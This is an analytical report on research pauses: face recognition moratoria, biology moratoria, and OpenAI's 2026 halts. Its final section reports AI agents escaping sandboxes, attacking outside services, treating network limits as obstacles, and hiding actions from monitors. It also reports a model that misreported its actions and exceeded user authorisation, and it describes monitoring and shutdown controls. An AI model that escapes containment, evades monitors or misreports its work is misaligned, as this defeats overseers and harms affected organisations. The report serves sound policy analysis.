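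All these measures stopped a sale or a use. Developers remained free to improve the technology, and they did.

NIST gives each algorithm a photo and a database of up to 12 million people, then counts how often the algorithm misses the right person. FedScoop reported that, with good-quality photos, the best algorithm failed about 5 percent of the time in 2010, at least 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. Grother and colleagues put the lowest failure rate near 0.1 percent in early 2021. Developers told NIST that the gains came from deep convolutional neural networks, which learn to spot small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones. Researchers had developed this method for images in general, so someone who wanted to stop face recognition in 2012 would have had to stop a lot of other work too.

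NIST results from different years need to be compared with care. In 2020 NIST removed unsuitable pictures from its test, including photos of tattoos and of faces on T-shirts, which lowered every algorithm's error rate. Companies also quote whichever NIST measure suits them. NEC (2021) announced an accuracy of 99.78 percent in August 2021, and by January 2024 its score on what appears to be the same test was 99.88 percent, according to Biometric Update, a fall in errors from 0.22 to 0.12 percent. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its errors on visa and border photos had dropped by more than 40 percent since its entry the year before, but gave no absolute rates.

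These low figures apply to clear photos taken with an attendant present. On pictures from airport-style kiosks, even the better algorithms in the 2021 report often had miss rates above 20 percent. A system without a person to check its results also needs a strict threshold, or it will keep naming the wrong people. When NIST allowed only one search in a thousand to produce a false match, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people they should have found, and nearly all the other leading algorithms missed more than 8 percent.

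The moratoria had no visible effect on the trend in face recognition accuracy. The largest gains came before 2018, and most of the leading developers had made no commitment to pause. None of the measures restricted research, so this is not evidence that a research halt would fail. But a research halt in June 2020 would have come too late to keep face recognition inaccurate.

### Counting the harms and the benefits

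In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues (2025) traced the path from vision research to patents, using more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. In a random sample of 100 of each, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia's press summary. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, partly because the field itself grew. Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers tend to call people "objects", which makes the potential for surveillance easy to miss.

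Data about people is a broad category, though. A car that brakes for a pedestrian has to detect a person, and so does a camera that focuses on a face. The 90 percent is better read as the share of research that could be used to watch people than as the share intended for it. But CSET notes that the published literature leaves out classified work and unpublished industry research, where one would expect to find much of the surveillance work.

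By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. The real number is probably higher, since police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. No count includes the harm done when people know they can be identified on camera at a protest.

Machine vision has recently had a large effect on weapons. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose their radio link to jamming just before impact. If the drone has vision software, the pilot can pick a target and the drone will follow it on its own for the last stretch. Bondar (2025), a Center for Strategic and International Studies report on Ukraine's autonomous weapons, puts the share of drones that hit their target at 10 to 20 percent without this autonomy and 70 to 80 percent with it. On those figures, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of five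 to ten. Whether that counts as a harm depends partly on which army has the drones, which is one reason states are reluctant to give up the technology.

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The trial is less conclusive about whether women end up healthier. Screening can find slow tumours that would never have caused trouble, so the number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better sign. That number was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically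 significant.

Road safety could be a larger benefit, because about 40,000 people a year die on US roads alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by about half. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has an interest in the result, but differences this large are unlikely to come only from favorable analysis. Its cars also carry radar and laser sensors, so vision accounts for only part of the difference.

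### What vision gave to the rest of AI

Vision research also changed areas of AI that don't involve images. In 2012 a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues had trained on two graphics chips won the main image-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. This result persuaded much of the field to take large neural networks seriously. Clark correctly suggested in 2020 that language research might be entering the same phase.

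The residual connection is one technique that language models took from computer vision. Developers wanted networks with more layers, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers made networks perform worse, even on their training data. He, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by changing what each layer passes on. If x is the input to a layer and F(x) is what the layer computes, an ordinary layer passes on F(x), and a residual layer passes on x + F(x). The residual layer then only has to learn a correction to x, which can be close to zero if no correction is useful. Adding x also gives the training signal a direct path back to the early layers. He and colleagues used this change to train a network of 152 layers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and has a residual connection around each of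 its main components.

A halt to vision research in 2012 would therefore have slowed language models as well, though it is hard to say by how much. Another group published a related idea, called highway networks, a few months before He and colleagues, so someone would probably have found a version of the trick while working on speech or text.

Safety research also benefited from computer vision. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to notice to a photo of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used a similar kind of search to find strings of text that made chatbots answer requests they should have refused. Researchers had spent years on attacks and failed defences for images before chatbots were capable enough to be worth attacking.

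Research into how neural networks work internally also began largely with images, partly because researchers can see what a unit responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) found units in a vision network that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and traced how the network combines them into a car detector. They called such connected groups circuits. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where he and his colleagues looked for circuits in language models. Small vision networks were cheap to run, public and harmless enough for researchers to practice on, and a halt to the whole field of computer vision would have ended that practice.

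By 2020 ideas were also moving from language research into vision, as researchers cut images into patches and fed them to transformers as if they were words. Redmon's current project uses this design, according to Ai2's *OlmoEarth*, and the 2025 detector YOLOv12 uses attention, the transformer's central mechanism. If only vision research were paused now, much of the relevant progress would continue in other fields. Researchers could apply it to images as soon as the pause ended, much as builders of land speed record cars adopted aircraft jet engines in the 1960s.

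A halt on vision research would also mean something different now than it would have in 2012. Vision was then a separate field with its own conferences and specialised models. A regulator could have defined it fairly easily but could not have policed it, because two graphics chips were enough for a breakthrough. In 2026 frontier models routinely process photographs, charts and computer screens. Halting vision would mean telling a handful of companies to train their main products without images, while thousands of smaller groups could go on refining existing open detectors.

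### Halting the research or halting the use

A halt to all vision research would probably have increased the risk of mistaken identity. Police already had face recognition when the best systems missed 4 percent of people even in good photos, and research brought that below 0.2 percent. Research is also the most likely way to narrow the accuracy gaps between demographic groups. Banning police face recognition searches, or forbidding arrests based on a match alone, reduces the risk directly, but these rules are weakened when a neighbouring force doesn't have them.

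Mass surveillance gets worse as computer vision improves, so a research halt makes more sense here. But it would have had to come before about 2014, while the best systems were still unreliable, and it would also have stopped the work behind cancer screening and emergency braking. Today's systems are accurate enough to follow people through a city with good cameras, and a halt would not remove them. Limits on use can still help wherever a government is willing to restrict itself. The EU's rules for the police are the most serious attempt, and their largest gap is the exemption for national security.

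Neither measure does much about weapons unless several states agree on it. Armies can use detectors that are already public, as the US Army did with Redmon's, and those run on cheap hardware. If civilian research stopped, armies would lose future improvements but could still track a tank. A treaty on one use, such as weapons that choose human targets without an operator, would address the danger more directly and wouldn't affect hospitals or car makers.

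A halt to vision research now looks least useful for reducing the risk of losing control over advanced AI. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did so by writing code and exploiting software flaws. A model without image input could not operate programs that exist only as pictures on a screen, but it could still type commands. Vision seems to contribute a small share of this risk, and it has supplied some of the tools for studying the rest. Under the break-even condition for targeted pauses, an area like that is a poor choice for a pause.

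## Research moratoria in biology

Biologists have stopped research several times, always in a narrow area. They paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and work on a bird flu virus in 2012. In 2014 the US government withheld money from experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous. These measures applied to research, whereas companies and governments limited only the sale and use of face recognition. They are the closest precedents for a targeted pause in AI, although most of the people who had to comply worked at universities and public institutes, not at companies.

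### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to attach foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They usually put the plasmids in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried that new genes might spread from the laboratory to people and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

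The academy's committee answered in July 1974 with an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One was building plasmids that would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Experiments with other animal DNA could continue, though the committee wanted scientists to think carefully before starting them.

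The committee had no power over anyone's laboratory. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. If so, no work moved elsewhere, but a seven-month halt gave scientists little reason to move it.

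Scientists were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading, and the committee proposed an international meeting early in 1975 to discuss both. About 150 scientists met that February at Asilomar, in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded their agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, the lowest of which required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used only bacteria that had been rigorously tested to confirm they could not grow outside the laboratory. Three kinds of work stayed on hold: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin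 genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The scientists learned little about the hazards during the pause. They found the risks extremely difficult to evaluate, and they did not know how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. But they realised that they could breed bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive there, which they thought could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The pause ended because researchers had a credible way to contain the danger, although nobody had yet measured the danger.

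They planned to begin with strict rules and relax them as knowledge improved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with rules that cover all biohazards and are less strict for low-risk research.

### H5N1 influenza, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. It does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Critics feared that the altered viruses might escape or that someone would copy the methods.

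In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and stop experimenting with the viruses they had already made. Studies of strains found in nature could continue. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes what followed as a "year-long moratorium". The researchers ended it in January 2013, except for those working in the United States or with US funding, who had to wait until the US government set its conditions.

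Most of the year was spent arguing about rules, and it produced no new safety method comparable to the weakened bacteria of 1975. The halt applied only to laboratory work, and both groups published their methods in mid-2012, while it was still in force. Anyone could then read how to do the work, but few people had the right laboratory. Moving the work would have been hard because it needs high containment and the leaders of both groups that had done it had agreed to stop.

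### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

These ferret experiments are a form of gain-of-function research. In its broadest sense, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability (U.S. Government, 2014). The dispute is about the small part of this research that makes a pathogen more dangerous to people.

On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped funding some gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* limited the halt to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

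Research on naturally occurring viruses was exempt, according to the trade newsletter Instrument Business Outlook. The government could refuse new grants, but it could only encourage researchers to stop work that it was already funding or that others funded. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, called it "really excellent news".

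The pause was to last until the federal government adopted a new policy. An advisory board would draft recommendations while other experts assessed risks and benefits. According to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), this process was supposed to end in 2015, but it took until December 2017, about three times as long as expected. Funding then resumed under the resulting framework, in which an HHS panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments before they were funded.

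Critics doubt that the pause did much else. According to the magazine Reason (2025), they have long argued that neither the pause nor the later rules restricted the most dangerous experiments. Work could continue with private or foreign money, and nobody counted it, so the records don't show whether research moved abroad or stopped.

### The suspension of 2025 and the ban of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced in June that the agency would terminate such projects in "countries of concern" or countries with poor oversight, suspend the rest until a new policy was in place, and accept no requests for exceptions.

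The order's definition was much wider than the 2014 one. It covered any infectious agent or toxin and seven possible outcomes, including resistance to treatment and the ability to evade the immune system. NIH suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease and wants the funding restored. Twelve of these fell under the clause on drug resistance, mostly because the researchers were looking for the genes that already make tuberculosis hard to treat. NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen studies that the agency's own reviewers considered safe. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it. Some suspended projects studied antibodies and used no pathogens, according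 to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in Science.

The replacement policy was due in 2025 and came out in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of any of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The ban includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Projects that only might reach one of the outcomes go to an independent review body, which should decide within 90 days. Researchers who find that an experiment falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

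The exemptions leave two large gaps. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and the government acknowledges that it needs a new law to stop such work. However, universities that take federal money must report this work every year, and those that ignore the rules risk losing their other grants. Purely computational research is also usually exempt, even if it designs new forms of a pathogen, as long as nobody builds them. The White House is to convene a group to monitor how AI contributes to this kind of work.

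Lipsitch, who welcomed the 2014 pause, thinks the new policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, however, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban's coverage of experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

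NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension imposed on projects in 2025 will be lifted once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The policy sets two deadlines for guidance, in November 2026 and January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the projects as paused.

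| Halt | Who stopped the work | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists, by agreement | Until a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months |
| More transmissible H5N1, 2012 | Flu researchers, by agreement | 60 days | About a year, longer with US money |
| Three kinds of virus, 2014 | US government, as funder | About a year | 3 years and 2 months |
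| Dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025 | US government, as funder | Until a new policy, due in 2025 | Still in force after 17 months |

### Why some halts worked better than others

Few people could have broken any of these halts. In 1974 several groups were only beginning to plan recombinant DNA experiments, and the committee included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique. The people who asked for restraint were giving up their own experiments, as the flu researchers did in 2012, and this probably persuaded others more than an outsider's appeal would have.

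Money also helped. NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and most American universities can't risk losing its grants. This gives it leverage without inspections. Under the 2026 policy, researchers declare whether their own project is dangerous, their university certifies the declaration, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects declared not dangerous. A false declaration puts far more money at risk than the one experiment is worth.

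In 1974 scientists could tell whether an experiment was on the list by looking at what they planned to build, but the later rules depend on what the experiment might produce, which is harder to know. Gronvall objects that researchers run experiments because they can't predict the result. The 2026 policy tries to address this by counting an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but experts will disagree about that as well. A pause on an AI capability has the same weakness, because a model can pick up a skill that its developer never meant to teach, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with hacking. A pause on a training method, such as reinforcement learning above a certain amount of compute, is more like the 1974 list because developers know in advance whether they are using it.

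All these halts had a condition for ending, so naming one is not enough to make a pause end on time. In 1974 the condition was tied to a meeting, and the scientists who wanted to resume work organised it. In 2014 and 2025 it was a new government policy, and the officials who had to write it lost nothing when they were late. The H5N1 pause had a precise end date, but it overran because it actually depended on governments accepting the research. A pause is more likely to end on time if the people responsible for meeting the condition also want the work to resume. But they may be tempted to declare the condition met before it is, which is a reason to have someone else check.

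### Do temporary bans become permanent?

One contributor to the 2023 debate about pausing AI argued that supporters of a short pause might get an indefinite one. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. These might begin as a temporary ban that governments keep extending because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, or take the form of regulation so strict that it amounts to a ban. He thought this would be worse than a brief pause because it would delay the benefits of AI and might require a global police state to maintain for decades.

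His main examples of temporary halts that lasted were nuclear tests, nuclear power in Germany, human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes. The nuclear test example is weak. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the others followed. The 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground came after the moratorium collapsed, and it let testing continue underground.

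Germany is a better example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended for three months its recent decision to let old reactors run longer. Parliament then voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last three shut in 2023. But an earlier government had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium returned the country to a policy with a lot of support.

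The cases from genetics fit the argument best. California banned human cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. In December 2015 the US Congress barred regulators for one year from considering trials that use gene-edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It then renewed the ban year after year, and the ban shows little sign of ending. Few people want these procedures badly enough to campaign for them, and many object on moral grounds, so politicians have little reason to let the bans lapse.

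The same argument included the 1974 and 2014 halts as examples of pauses that people quickly lifted. The 2014 example is now weaker because, although funding resumed in 2017, a suspension in 2025 led to a ban in 2026 with no end date. Some suspended projects can return after review, and the White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban is still the strongest evidence for the argument in this area of research. It also suggests that how long a ban lasts depends on officials' view of the research. The 2014 pause ended under officials who wanted the research to continue with better oversight, while the 2026 policy came from a government that considered much of it unacceptable.

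For AI, political pressure would probably favor ending a pause, because companies with a great deal of money at stake would push to resume from the first day, as nobody did for cloning. An indefinite ban therefore seems less likely than the biological cases suggest, unless a serious accident changes public opinion as Fukushima did in Germany. The demand for proof of safety is a more realistic worry. The Asilomar participants avoided it by asking only that precautions match the estimated risk.

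### How far the comparison with AI goes

The scientists at Asilomar noted in 1975 that nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use, so no company lost sales during the moratorium. But Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the following year, and NIH's guidelines did not bind companies it did not fund. AI developers already sell the technology that a pause would affect, and each month of delay can lose them customers to a rival, so they would give up far more in a voluntary halt than Boyer did in 1974.

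AI models are much easier to copy than virus experiments. Someone who reads how to alter H5N1 still needs a high-containment laboratory, trained staff and a sample of the virus or the means to make one, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run it. A halt to new AI research therefore leaves more of the existing danger in place than a halt to virus experiments does.

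No funder of AI has the position that NIH has in American biology. Investors and customers pay for frontier models, so no government can stop that work by withholding grants. Withholding grants could stop much academic AI research, but academic researchers rarely build the most dangerous systems, and some of them study how to make those systems safe.

In other respects the comparison is closer. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, about as many as there were groups able to do the ferret experiments, so a pause on training new frontier models, or on the automated research that companies run inside their own data centres, would involve few decision-makers. AI also has suppliers who could do part of a funder's job. From July 2027, federally funded researchers in the United States will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy, and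 the makers of advanced chips and the owners of data centres have comparable power over AI developers.

The most useful precedent from Asilomar may be the use of weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which let scientists run risky experiments with less danger instead of banning them. AI researchers can do something similar by testing a risky training method on a small or filtered model. However, such tests reveal less about much stronger models, and a model that can find its own way out of a sandbox is harder to contain than weakened bacteria.

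## Pauses by AI companies in 2026

After its models broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its research several times over three months and cancelled the release of one model. Unlike the biologists who asked their whole field to stop in 1974, OpenAI paused only its own work, and its competitors carried on. Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from OpenAI.

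### The halts of July and August

OpenAI had a chance to stop the test earlier. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, but the people on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted every run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

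On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at the level below, "High", must have adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a Critical model to have them during development too. OpenAI therefore paused Astra jobs that did not meet a stricter security standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the July attack and described the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

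On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two-week pause had apparently ended by then, so outsiders could not check it while it lasted. Smaller training runs continued, partly to collect the evidence that would justify starting the large one. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first, which should have kept the delay to that work short.

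Engineers used the time to isolate the programs that run model-written code, cut internet connections and extend monitoring. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When something looks wrong, more powerful automated systems review the whole sequence of actions, and OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are supposed to pause the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The new rule makes stopping the default, whereas in June the people on call had let the test run.

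OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. The company will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no total.

Astra jobs could resume once their systems met the new security standard, which staff can check for each system. The condition for the largest run was vaguer. It would wait until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, but OpenAI named no test score or date. The company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, while still applying it.

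### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to contact a public chatbot, asked it a trial question about France and then sent it 18 requests for help. Staff received an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, and they stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the 30-minute rule from August covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by two hours.

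OpenAI had written a safety case for this work, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to go ahead. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false. After stopping that run, the company stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all inference in which those models used tools.

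OpenAI decided to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the company also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

This pause was broader than the August one because it also restricted the use of existing models. Stopping training removes only step hazard. Stopping tool use also removes some of the state hazard, because a model without tools can do much less damage. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that products already on sale were unaffected and that OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week.

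OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's count of "11 days" since the pause began. OpenAI counted from 20 September, when staff stopped the single run. It decided on the wider halt later, and the news came out only around 25 September, so the full halt may have lasted closer to a week.

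During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's setup of its own services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI had already cut back its internet connections after July, keeping some for purposes such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

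One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but released a new version only after OpenAI told them that attackers could exploit it. The release made other companies safer too.

The main lasting change is that OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored web pages and simulated sites, without live internet access. It will keep this rule until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not explain what that would take. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI added a central control system in November that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it now requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents.

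| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attack on outside services | Frontier models running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Other research | A safety decision on each job |
| August, Astra | Possible critical cyber capability | Astra jobs below the new security standard | Jobs that met it | Meeting the standard |
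| August, reinforcement learning | Both of the above | Training of models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest run, for longer | Smaller training runs | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| September | An agent reaching the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Products, new releases and red-teaming | Gap closed and more red-teaming done |

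### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting honestly which actions it had taken and at asking users before going beyond what they had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

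Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent that gets past obstacles and still stays within its limits. The agent that contacted a chatbot in September failed in this way, treating a restriction as another obstacle to get past.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models, and OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. According to the blogger thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman described the decision on television as the normal course of business. That is probably fair, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and still had a new model to sell, and customers would not have liked an agent that misreported its own work. The decision protected those customers but did little to reduce the danger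 from models inside the company.

### What rivals did

In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios. In February, it had softened its own promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up.

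By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. But in its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had the stronger models then, should return the favour by quietly holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up.

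Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted limits on their models' internet access. Anthropic had recently begun to restrict access for its newest models when OpenAI announced its rule in October, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. Anthropic had had incidents of its own, though, so its restrictions may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's pause.

These weeks reveal little about whether a company that pauses alone loses its place, because OpenAI's pauses were far too short to test that.

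### What can be inferred from them

The September incident was much smaller than the July one. One agent asked a chatbot for help, and staff stopped it the same day, whereas in July many agents attacked other companies. The August changes may have helped, but OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the usual safeguards on the July models to test their hacking skills, while the September agent was doing a search exercise. There was no comparable group of agents working under the old security, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the pause.

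Counting incidents doesn't help much either, because the company was also looking harder for them. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it would have recorded fewer incidents if it had not searched its logs.

OpenAI published facts that embarrassed it, including the failed shutdown, which makes its account of what happened more believable. The account is weaker evidence of whether the problems are fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*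 (2026).

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Evaluators embedded in the company could settle such questions faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best sign that the pauses redirected effort. The time staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and it grew faster after the company's response to the July incident. No other major research area gained as much in absolute terms. Supporters of a pause would want this shift, but some of the increase came from new hires, and a frightening incident might have moved people to safety work without any pause.

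Figures in the same document may show a rebound. The median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose 62 percent from September to October. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, and some may reflect a low September figure, if the halt on tool use covered these agents.

### The pace of pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its progress that seems to make the pauses look trivial. The measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

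loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that in predicting the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, where a perfect score is 0. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, after what look like small improvements.

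METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. The published points roughly agree with METR's estimate. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed until GPT-5.2 in late 2025, about three years in all. It then fell by about 0.15 in less than a year, roughly six times as fast.

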